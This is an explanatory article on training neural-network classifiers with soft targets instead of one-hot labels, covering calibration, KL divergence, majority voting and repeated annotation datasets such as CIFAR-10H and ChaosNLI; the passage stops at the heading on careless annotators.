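# Training classifiers on soft targets instead of one-hot labels when inputs are ambiguous

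## Labels, class probabilities and ambiguous inputs

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and toads, or handwritten digits into 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labeled examples. The usual label names one class and treats it as certain, even when the photograph is blurred or the digit could be read in two ways. A soft target instead spreads probability over several classes. Soft targets matter most for ambiguous inputs, and their main expected benefit is a classifier whose stated confidence people can trust.

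### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here z_k is the logit of class k, K is the number of classes, and T is the temperature, usually 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2. The higher temperature doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the network predicts the same class, but with less confidence.

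Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Finite logits never produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so training on one-hot labels keeps pushing the logits apart, which can make the classifier overconfident.

### One-hot labels and soft targets

A one-hot label, or hard label, gives one class probability 1 and every other class 0. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) compare a one-hot label of (1, 0, 0) with a soft target of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the same three classes. Both are probability distributions, and the one-hot label is the extreme case.

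When several people label the same input, the standard practice is to keep only the majority vote as a one-hot label. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, since an input that splits its annotators 60–40 gets the same label as one on which they all agree.

A soft target does not necessarily reflect how ambiguous its input is. Label smoothing, for example, takes a fixed amount of probability (typically 0.1) from the labelled class and spreads it equally over all classes, so a clear 7 gets a target exactly as soft as a smudge does. The ideal soft target would give the true probability of each class y given the input x, written p(y|x). No classifier can predict better than one that knows these probabilities. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*,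 call them "clean" soft labels. They call soft labels "corrupted" when the labellers' subjectivity or a change in how the labels were collected has distorted them, which can make them differ a good deal from the clean ones.

### A task with known answers

For real photographs nobody knows p(y|x). It helps to have a task simple enough that anyone can work it out.

Suppose two equally common classes each produce a single number x. The first class produces numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, the second from a normal distribution with mean +1 and variance 1. The two bell curves overlap heavily. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second class at a given x is the height of its curve divided by the summed height of both:

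p(second | x) = exp(−(x−1)²/2) / [exp(−(x−1)²/2) + exp(−(x+1)²/2)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator gives 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), because (x+1)² − (x−1)² = 4x. This is a softmax with logits −x and x, so a very small model can represent the true probabilities exactly. If a trained model outputs the wrong probabilities, the cause is the training or the data.

| x | True probability of the second class | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
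|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The best possible rule is to guess the second class whenever x is above 0. It fails when a number from the first class falls more than one standard deviation above that class's mean, or a number from the second class falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. This is the Bayes error of the task, the error rate that remains even for a classifier that knows the true class probabilities, so more training data will not reduce it. For two classes, it equals the average, over all inputs, of the smaller of the two true probabilities. Ushio and his co-authors start from this formula.

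About 24% of inputs fall in the middle, between −0.5 and 0.5, and they account for 58% of a perfect classifier's mistakes.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

At the input x = 0.2, the ideal soft target is the vector of true class probabilities, p = (0.40, 0.60). A classifier that predicts q = (0.10, 0.90) picks the more likely class but is far too confident. Three quantities from information theory, computed here with natural logarithms, measure how far q is from p.

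Entropy measures the uncertainty in the target itself:

H(p) = −0.40 ln 0.40 − 0.60 ln 0.60 = 0.673

Entropy is zero for a one-hot label and largest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, the maximum is 0.693 nats, so the class at x = 0.2 is nearly as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. It takes minus the logarithm of each predicted probability and averages these, weighted by the target:

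H(p, q) = −0.40 ln 0.10 − 0.60 ln 0.90 = 0.984

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the extra loss from predicting q when the right distribution is p:

KL(p‖q) = 0.40 ln(0.40/0.10) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.90) = 0.311

The three fit together, since 0.673 + 0.311 = 0.984. In general,

cross-entropy = entropy of the target + KL divergence.

The entropy depends only on the target, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the KL divergence, which is zero exactly when the prediction equals the target. A network that fits this soft target perfectly still has a loss of 0.673, which people who watch training curves sometimes mistake for a failure to learn.

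With a one-hot label, the target's entropy is zero, so the minimum loss is also zero. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability predicted for the labelled class. If the example at x = 0.2 happens to be labelled "second class", a prediction of 0.90 for that class gives a loss of 0.105, while the correct prediction of 0.60 gives 0.511. The worse prediction therefore has the lower loss on that example.

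KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping p and q in the example gives 0.226 instead of 0.311. Singh and colleagues argue for putting the target first because this order heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a class that some annotators chose. That seems right. They also mistakenly state that, for a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the swapped version is smallest when the model predicts (1, 0, 0). Its value there is 0.51, whereas it is zero when the two distributions match. The two orders favour different predictions only when the model cannot match the target. The better reason for putting the target first is that, by the identity above, cross-entropy training minimises that version.

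### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains this with a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. If a classifier labels ten images with confidence 0.7, about seven of the labels should be correct. If only four are, the classifier is overconfident at that level.

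The standard summary number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by the probability of the predicted class. In each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Pavlovic works through nine predictions in five bins of equal width, of which the lowest two stay empty:

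| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is 0.104, where zero would mean perfect calibration. The choice of bins matters a good deal with so few predictions. Using ten bins instead of five raises the average to 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which bin includes the one prediction of exactly 0.70.

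Even a perfectly calibrated predictor can be far from the true class probabilities, as Ushio and colleagues point out. In the two-class task, a model that ignores x and always answers 0.5 is right half the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero. A model that outputs the true probabilities also has an ECE of zero, but its error rate is 15.9% instead of 50%. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so it does not establish that the predicted probabilities match p(y|x) for each input. ECE is also unreliable on ambiguous inputs because it compares each prediction with a single label.

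### Ambiguous inputs and wrong labels

An input is ambiguous when more than one class has substantial true probability. For example, some people read a handwritten digit with a long slanting stroke and a very short bar at the top as a 1, and others read it as a 7. Neither one-hot label describes the digit properly, and asking a more careful annotator will not help.

If someone labels a clearly written 7 as a 1, the input is unambiguous but the label is wrong. Once the label is corrected, a one-hot label is sufficient.

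The two-class task shows why ambiguous inputs and wrong labels are easy to confuse. At x = 0.2, 40% of the inputs come from the first class, so a label of "first class" there is not a mistake, even though the second class is more likely. If an input from the second class at x = 3 is labeled "first class", the label is wrong. A good classifier will disagree with the label in both cases. Valdenegro-Toro classes both annotator disagreement and incorrect labels as "data uncertainty", which more training data does not reduce. That is reasonable as a taxonomy, but someone preparing a dataset has to separate them, because annotator disagreement calls for a soft target and an incorrect label needs to be corrected.

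A label can be correct even when the image doesn't contain enough information to determine it. In MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, the labels came from the writing process. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, note that a digit written as a 7 is a 7 by its writer's intent, even if most other people would see a 1. CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, has a similar problem. Its makers searched the web for images of each class and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, so the label often depends on knowledge of the full-size picture. The annotators who later relabelled the test images saw only the shrunken versions, and Ushio and colleagues observe that this made their task harder and their answers less certain. True class probabilities depend on what the input x includes.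 The classifier gets the shrunken picture, so the relevant probabilities are those someone could infer from that version.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets. For all but the two largest sets, five crowd workers checked every flagged example. In MNIST's 10,000 test images, the workers rejected 15 labels, and for 10 of those a majority agreed on the replacement that the software proposed. In ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels but agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428. For the rest, they saw both classes in the picture, saw neither, or could not reach a majority. Around half of the label errors counted in ImageNet therefore had no obvious one-hot correction.

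Ambiguity is harder to count because the result depends on how it is defined. When Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio re-annotated a subset of MNIST with about six people per image, the majority label changed for only about 3% of images, but annotators disagreed on about 40%. Some of that disagreement is surely carelessness, since one mistaken click is enough to produce it. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which an object in a photograph is ambiguous only if two or more classes tie for the most votes, and finds that fewer than 1% of objects qualify. A 60–40 split, like the one at x = 0.2, would not count as ambiguous under that definition.

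### Where soft targets come from

The most accurate source of soft targets is an analytic model, an explicit formula for how each class produces inputs. Bayes' rule then gives the true class probabilities, as it did for the two bell curves. Few real datasets come with such a model. A second source is a teacher, a trained network whose output probabilities serve as targets for another network, the student. A third is a group of people who each label the same input. The share choosing each class, called the annotator distribution, can be used in place of p(y|x).

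## How one-hot labels lead to overconfidence

One-hot labels are easier to collect than any of these soft targets, and in principle a classifier can train on them without becoming overconfident. Overconfidence comes from the way networks train on these labels, from the randomness of a single label, and from replacing several people's answers with the majority's.

### One-hot labels can recover the true probabilities

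Suppose each label is a random draw from the true class probabilities p at its input. The two-class task works this way, since an input at x = 0.2 comes from the second class 60% of the time. Suppose also that data are unlimited, so that every input turns up again and again with a fresh label. The average loss of a prediction q at that input then splits into entropy and KL divergence as before, and the KL term is never negative:

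average loss = Σ p_k · (−ln q_k) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p_k ln(q_k/p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (q_k/p_k − 1) = Σ q_k − Σ p_k = 0

The second line uses ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. It assumes every p_k is above zero, as in the two-class task.

Cross-entropy on one-hot labels is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true class probabilities. Out of 100 inputs at x = 0.2, about 60 are labeled "second class" and 40 "first class". Predicting 0.60 for the second class gives the lowest total loss, even though each input's own loss would be lower with a prediction closer to its label. The standard name for a loss with this property is "strictly proper" (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Early Stopping*). The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label, is also strictly proper.

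The proof requires labels sampled from p, infinitely many labels for each input, and a model that can make any prediction for any input. Real training sets almost never meet the second condition, and majority voting violates the first.

### Memorising a label

A real training set contains each photograph once, with one label that stays the same through every epoch (a full pass over the training set). The gradient of the loss shows what a network does with such an input. By the softmax formula, the loss for label y is

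−ln q_y = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a one-hot label, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit z_k is q_k − 1 for the labelled class and q_k for every other class, where q_k is the predicted probability of class k. The full gradient is q − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot vector for the labelled class y. With a soft target p, it is q − p. Training moves the logits against the gradient, so a logit goes up when its entry in the gradient is negative.

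Take an input at x = 0.2 whose single label happens to be "second class". The gradient on the second-class logit is then:

| Predicted probability of the second class | With the one-hot label | With the soft target (0.40, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.39 |

With the soft target, the gradient is zero when the model predicts 0.60, and it reverses if the prediction goes higher. With the one-hot label, the gradient shrinks as the prediction approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two logits. The correct prediction of 0.60 needs a gap of only 0.4, while 0.99 needs 4.6, 0.999 needs 6.9, and each further nine adds about 2.3.

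The memorised prediction is expensive on new data. If the network predicts 0.99 at a point where the truth is 0.60, its average loss on fresh labels is

−0.60 ln 0.99 − 0.40 ln 0.01 = 1.85 nats

against a minimum of 0.67. That is the lucky case. In 40% of cases the one label in the training set is "first class", the network memorises that instead, and the loss is 2.77. Averaged over both cases, memorising costs 2.22 nats. It also costs accuracy. The memorised class matches a fresh label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whereas always guessing the second class is right 60% of the time.

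Unlimited data would prevent this overconfidence because the gradients from different labels would balance. Sixty labels with gradient q − 1 and forty with gradient q average to q − 0.60, the soft-target gradient. A small model gets some of the same benefit from neighbouring inputs. The one-weight model that fits the two-class task cannot raise its confidence at x = 0.2 without also raising it at x = 0.3, where some labels disagree, but a network with millions of weights can treat the two inputs separately.

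A linear model can reach the same extreme if it has enough weights. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) recall in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that when logistic regression (a softmax on a weighted sum of the inputs) has more weights than training examples, some setting of the weights separates the classes perfectly. No finite weights then minimise the loss, so the weights grow without limit during gradient descent, and the predicted probabilities end up close to 0 or 1 everywhere.

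Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) prove in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* that if a model can represent the true class probabilities, training on one-hot labels and training on those probabilities lead to the same best model when data are unlimited. They also prove that this model has the lowest possible loss on every example, and therefore on any finite training set, only when the targets are the true probabilities. With one-hot labels, an overfitted model often has a lower training loss than this best model.

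In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) tracked this process in a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate tenfold, the loss on test images began to rise, and so did the expected calibration error. The rise in loss came entirely from images that the network misclassified, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. Predictions became more peaked on both groups, so the network's confidence increased on its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

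Their explanation is that a network can classify every training image correctly and still reduce its loss by enlarging its weights. This enlarges all the logits, including those for test images it gets wrong. They supported this by training the same network with focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already handles confidently. Between epochs 150 and 250, the last-layer weights of the cross-entropy network grew larger than those of the focal-loss networks, at about the time the cross-entropy network's calibration deteriorated.

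Stopping training earlier is an imperfect remedy. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the cross-entropy network from the epoch with the best calibration on validation data, its test error was significantly higher. Berta and colleagues show why no stopping point is ideal. They split the loss into calibration error, which adjusting the predicted probabilities could remove, and refinement error, which remains after the best such adjustment and reflects how well the model separates the classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimized neither.

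Both experiments used CIFAR-10's original labels, and most CIFAR-10 images are clear. They show overconfidence in general and don't say much about ambiguous inputs. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, come closer to a direct test. They used CIFAR-10H, a collection of about 50 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 80% of those images for 200 epochs. Each image got a one-hot label drawn at random from its annotator distribution. In one version they redrew the label every epoch, and in the others they held it fixed for 5, 10 or 50 epochs. Then they measured cross-entropy against the annotator distributions of held-out images:

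| Epochs before redrawing the label | Cross-entropy against annotator distribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 0.605 |
| 50 | 0.669 |

All four versions draw labels from the same distributions and differ only in how long the network has to fit each draw. Results got worse each time the labels were held longer, and every version that held labels fixed did worse than redrawing them in all five repeated runs. This is the clearest evidence that keeping a one-hot label fixed is itself harmful.

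Singh and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. On all three of their datasets, validation loss started rising earlier with one-hot labels than with annotator distributions, and their hyperparameter search selected more epochs for the soft targets (20 vs. 15, 20 vs. 10, and 15 vs. 10). But the search also selected different learning rates for the two kinds of label, and the one-hot labels were majority votes, which have a separate problem.

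### The noise in a single label

Even a network that sees each input only once receives a label that is partly luck. The size of that luck follows from the gradient q − e_y. Suppose y is a draw from p. The vector e_y contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so its average is p, and the average of the matrix e_y e_yᵀ is Diag(p), the matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The covariance of e_y is therefore

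Cov(e_y) = Diag(p) − ppᵀ

The prediction q is a constant here, so the gradient q − e_y has the same covariance and an average of q − p. Its average squared length is the squared length of the average plus the sum of the variances, which stand on the diagonal:

E‖q − e_y‖² = ‖q − p‖² + 1 − ‖p‖²

With a soft target, the squared error is just ‖q − p‖². Using one sampled label instead of the probabilities adds 1 − ‖p‖² on average. This extra term is 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48 at x = 0.2. It falls to 0.21 at x = 1, where the second class has probability 0.88, and to 0.005 at x = 3. It is zero for an input with only one possible class and 0.9 for a ten-way tie.

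The gradient noise does not fade as the classifier improves. If the model predicts the correct probabilities, (0.40, 0.60), at x = 0.2, a label of "second class" still gives a gradient of (0.4, −0.4), and a label of "first class" gives (−0.6, 0.6). Their squared lengths are 0.32 and 0.72, and the mean, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, is again 0.48. Averaging the labels of m annotators into a soft target divides the noise by m, so six annotators reduce it from 0.48 to 0.08.

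Gheibi and Ghazizadeh state both formulas and checked them on CIFAR-10H. They ranked images by annotator entropy and by the variance of the network's last-layer gradient, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.94.

Bai and colleagues show that logistic regression becomes overconfident when fitted to one-hot labels, even though the noise in those labels averages to zero. This happens even when the logistic model is exactly right for the data, the labels are drawn from the true probabilities, and there are far more examples than weights. At every confidence level above 0.5, the fitted classifier's confidence exceeds the true probability by about C·d/n, where d is the number of weights, n is the number of examples, and C is a positive number that depends on the confidence level.

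The reason is geometric. Write w* for the true weights and ŵ for the fitted ones. The fit follows the accidents of the particular labels, which leaves ŵ slightly too long and pointing slightly in the wrong direction. Among all inputs to which the model assigns log-odds s (the logarithm of the predicted probability divided by one minus it), the true probability averages

E[σ(a·s + b·Z)], with a = cos θ · ‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖ and b = sin θ · ‖w*‖

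Here σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−t)), θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, and Z is a standard normal variable. Excess length and a wrong angle both reduce a below 1, which moves the true probability towards 0.5. The random term moves its average further in that direction, because σ flattens out at high values, so a downward swing lowers it more than an equal upward swing raises it. If w* has length 1 and the fitted weights are 10% too long and 20 degrees off, the true probability averages 0.76 when the model predicts 0.80.

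This error comes entirely from sampling the labels. If the same regression had the true probabilities as targets, each input would give one exact linear equation for the weights, and as many independent inputs as there are weights would be enough to determine w* exactly.

Bai and colleagues simulated the setting with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples. Logistic regression was overconfident throughout, more so with fewer examples, and the formula almost matched the simulated curves. They also ran it on raw pixels from the first five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, where it was again overconfident. A linear model is surely wrong for photographs, so they redrew all the labels from the fitted model to make it correct by construction, and the overconfidence became worse.

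Bai and colleagues' claim that having too many weights is not the only cause of overconfidence seems well supported. Their phrase "inherently overconfident" needs some qualification. The theorem covers logistic regression without any penalty on large weights, and they note that a penalty generally reduces the error. The theorem also lets the number of weights grow with the number of examples. If the number of weights stays fixed instead, the leading error is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. Replacing the logistic function with a specially designed curve also made the classifier underconfident, though only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51.

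### Majority voting changes the target

Memorising and noise both affect labels that are honest draws from p. A majority vote is a draw from something else. If m people label an input independently, and each chooses the second class with probability p, the majority falls on the second class with probability

Σ_{i > m/2} C(m, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^{m−i}

where m is odd and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of m. At x = 0.2, with p = 0.6, this gives:

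| Voters | Probability that the majority picks the likelier class | Log-odds compared with the truth | Extra loss against the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1 × | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.5 × | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.9 × | 0.015 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 2.8 × | 0.057 |
| 51 | 0.93 | 6.2 × | 0.42 |

Minimizing cross-entropy still recovers the label probabilities, but these are now the probabilities of the majority vote rather than of an individual person's label. With 51 voters and unlimited data, a perfectly trained classifier will predict 0.93 at a point where four people in ten disagree with the majority. The last column gives the KL divergence of its prediction from the true distribution. Accuracy does not suffer because the more likely class stays the same, so anyone who checks only accuracy will not notice the overconfidence.

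Majority voting reduces label noise. The extra term 1 − ‖p‖² falls from 0.48 for a single label to 0.14 for a majority vote over 51 answers. Keeping the same 51 answers as an annotator distribution reduces it to 0.01 and, unlike voting, leaves the expected target unchanged.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes logistic regression with m annotators per input who all follow the same logistic model. As the number of inputs grows, a model fit to all the individual labels approaches the true weights. A model fit to majority votes approaches weights that point in the right direction but are too large by a factor that grows in proportion to √m, which makes its predictions overconfident. Its probabilities roughly match the chance that a majority of m annotators would choose a label, rather than the chance that a single annotator would.

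Their experiments agree with the theory, within limits. They fitted a linear classifier to features from a pretrained network, using 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each photograph with 39 labels. Using all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration than using majority votes. They saw little difference on the full CIFAR-10H dataset, where more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels. A difference appeared when they kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. The harm from majority voting therefore depends on how much of the dataset is ambiguous.

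Cheng and colleagues also give the best argument for majority voting. When annotators differ in reliability, or the model of how they answer is wrong, a classifier fit to all the labels eventually stops getting better at finding the class boundary as the number of annotators grows. A classifier fit to majority votes keeps improving, though slowly. Majority voting can therefore make sense for someone who wants only the predicted class and doesn't trust the annotators, but the calibration problem remains.

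In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on data with three clusters, two of them clear. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, but majority voting gives every point the same label. After training on the voted labels, the network had a calibration error of 3.25% against those labels and 6.26% against labels drawn from the true distribution. Temperature scaling, the standard correction for overconfidence, lowered the first error to 1.11% when fitted to the voted labels but raised the second to 9.64%. It made the network more overconfident because the voted labels did not record the annotators' disagreement.

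With a full-size network, it is harder to separate the harm done by majority voting from the harm done by memorisation. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's CIFAR-10H experiments, training on majority-vote labels gave a final calibration error of 0.070, against 0.019 for training on annotator distributions, while accuracy was about the same (85.7% and 86.9%). But the majority-vote labels also stayed fixed for all 200 epochs, and their experiment with redrawn labels suggests that this alone explains a good part of the gap.

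### When more data is enough

If the only problem is noise, it is reasonable to collect more inputs instead of more labels per input, because one-hot labels recover the true class probabilities given enough data. Among n labels near x = 0.2, the share of "second class" typically misses the true 0.60 by about √(0.24/n), which is 0.15 for ten labels and 0.05 for a hundred. The overconfidence that Bai and colleagues found also shrinks with more data, in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

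Tao and colleagues adjusted a single number, the temperature of a trained network, on 5,000 CIFAR-10H images. The calibration error against the annotator distribution was 1.51% with all of the roughly 51 annotations per image, 1.53% with one randomly drawn annotation per image, and 4.29% with voted labels. One-hot labels were therefore adequate here when they were drawn at random instead of chosen by vote. A whole network has far more than one number to fit, so this doesn't show that 5,000 single labels are enough to train one.

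New inputs reduce the overconfidence that comes from memorising, but repeated passes over the same inputs increase it. Berta and colleagues cite research in which models that went through a very large dataset once, as in the pre-training of large models, were often well calibrated without correction. Overconfidence tends to return when people fine-tune such a model on a smaller dataset for several epochs. Training for several epochs is also normal for tabular data. More data therefore prevents overconfidence from memorising mainly where data are so plentiful that nobody needs to repeat them.

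A real network can't fit arbitrary probabilities at every input. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the models people train are unlikely to include one that predicts the true probabilities. The paper proves a weaker result, that a model is close to calibrated if no smooth adjustment of its predictions would reduce its loss by much. Well-trained networks plausibly meet this condition. But the guarantee is relative to the labels used in the loss, so a network trained on majority votes can meet the condition and end up calibrated to the votes.

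When labels are set by majority vote, training on more inputs only brings the classifier closer to 0.93, the probability that the majority chooses the label. Adding voters per input moves this target further from 0.60, the probability that a single voter chooses it. Someone who knew the number of voters and knew that they voted independently could in principle recover 0.60 from 0.93 by inverting the binomial formula. Cheng and colleagues show that this gets harder as the number of voters grows, even when the logistic model is known to be right. When the number of voters m is large, the majority is practically certain except where opinion is almost evenly split, so only about one input in √m still carries information about the probabilities. Keeping the individual votes is much easier, and the dataset's creator has already paid for them.

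## Telling ambiguous inputs from wrong labels with repeated annotation

Anyone who finds a doubtful label in a training set has to decide whether to correct it or soften it. This is hard to decide from one label, because a wrong label looks the same as a reasonable label on an ambiguous input. Collecting more labels from independent annotators usually makes it possible to tell the two apart.

Two examples come from ChaosNLI, a collection of repeated labels for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral) given a context. In one, the context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. In the other, the context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety.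 Each pair originally had three labels for entailment and two for neutral, so the majority label was "entailment" for both. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each pair in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. The headphones pair got 93 votes for neutral and 7 for entailment, so "neutral" is a reasonable correction. The parachute pair split 50–50, so no one-hot label fits it and its soft target is (0.5, 0.5).

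### Three collections of repeated labels

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by 2,571 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker sorted 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten class names. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the 14 workers who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 judgments, between 47 and 63 per image and 51 on average. Each session took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50, so wages totalled less than $4,000.

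ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets. From SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues chose only pairs on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These were the most disputed pairs, and the changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

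Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, collected more information from each of fewer people. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, contains labels from 248 people for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with about six annotators per image. Each annotator gave the most likely class and its probability, optionally a second class and its probability, and any classes the image definitely did not show. Of the 1,000 images, 886 were the ones with the most divided CIFAR-10H votes.

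### What to ask

Asking annotators to choose one label is quick (CIFAR-10H workers spent about 4.5 seconds per image), but Collins and colleagues make a good argument that the votes measure only how much annotators differ from one another. Suppose 60% of annotators are sure that a picture shows a cat and 40% are sure it shows a dog. The vote is 60–40. If instead every annotator is 60% sure of "cat" and 40% sure of "dog", they all choose "cat" and the vote is 100–0. Asking annotators for probabilities and averaging them gives 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" in both cases.

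Stated probabilities need some processing because an annotator's answers may not add up to 100%. If an annotator gives "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, Collins and colleagues spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other classes that the annotator did not rule out. If only "ship" and "airplane" remain, each gets 5%. They then average the annotators' distributions. The entropy of the resulting targets had a moderate correlation of 0.6 with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes, though choosing mostly disputed images probably lowered it. The method needs fewer annotators, but each answer takes considerably longer. People can also misjudge their own certainty, so a stated probability may differ from p(y|x).

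Annotators can also choose several classes for the same input. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators gave each of 500 MNLI pairs as many labels as they liked, with a one-sentence explanation for each label. The explanations make it possible to check later whether a label had a sensible reason.

If annotators can choose several classes, choosing "cat" and "dog" can mean that the picture shows one or the other, or that it shows both. When Northcutt and colleagues asked workers about suspicious ImageNet labels, a majority saw both proposed classes in 597 images. A photograph of a cat and a dog is not ambiguous, and a soft target of (0.5, 0.5) would be wrong for it because softmax probabilities treat the classes as mutually exclusive. Such images need a classifier that can output several classes at once.

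The narrowest question to put to annotators is whether the existing label, which they are shown, is right. They can answer yes, no or unsure. This is cheap, but a "no" doesn't identify the right class.

### How noisy a vote share is

The usual soft target is the distribution of annotator votes. If 30 of 50 people choose "cat" and 20 choose "dog", the target is 0.6 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0 for every other class. With m independent votes, the observed share of a class whose true share is p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). The table shows this error for an input with a true 60–40 split, along with two other consequences of having few votes.

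| Votes | Standard error at p = 0.6 | Chance that a 60–40 input gets a unanimous vote | Chance that a class with p = 0.1 gets no votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 28% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.6% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.07 | almost 0 | 0.5% |

With five votes, about one ambiguous input in eleven looks clear because all the votes agree. Less likely classes also tend to get no votes, which makes their target probability zero. Adding a constant to every class's count prevents these zeros, but the constant has to be small. With ten classes, adding 0.1 to each count gives the winner of a 5–0 vote a target probability of 0.85, whereas adding 1 gives it 0.40.

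Small samples also make clear inputs look ambiguous. Suppose 90% of inputs are clear and each annotator labels these correctly 98% of the time, while the other 10% have a true 60–40 split. Five votes then come out as follows:

| Vote | Among clear inputs | Among ambiguous inputs | Share of such votes that come from ambiguous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 4–1 | 9% | 34% | 29% |
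| 3–2 | 0.4% | 58% | 94% |

Under these assumptions, a 3–2 vote is strong evidence of ambiguity, but a 4–1 vote is poor evidence either way. Softening every 4–1 label would mostly affect clear inputs.

It therefore makes sense to collect votes in two rounds. In this example, 18% of inputs get a split vote from the first five people. Collecting 50 more votes on only those inputs brings the average to about 14 votes per input. The target should use only the new votes, because the input was sent to the second round for a split in the first five, which therefore overstate the disagreement. Nie and colleagues did the same with their disputed pairs. The method misses ambiguous inputs whose first five votes happened to agree. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, lower than the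 0.80 of the disputed pairs but well above zero.

### Careless annotators

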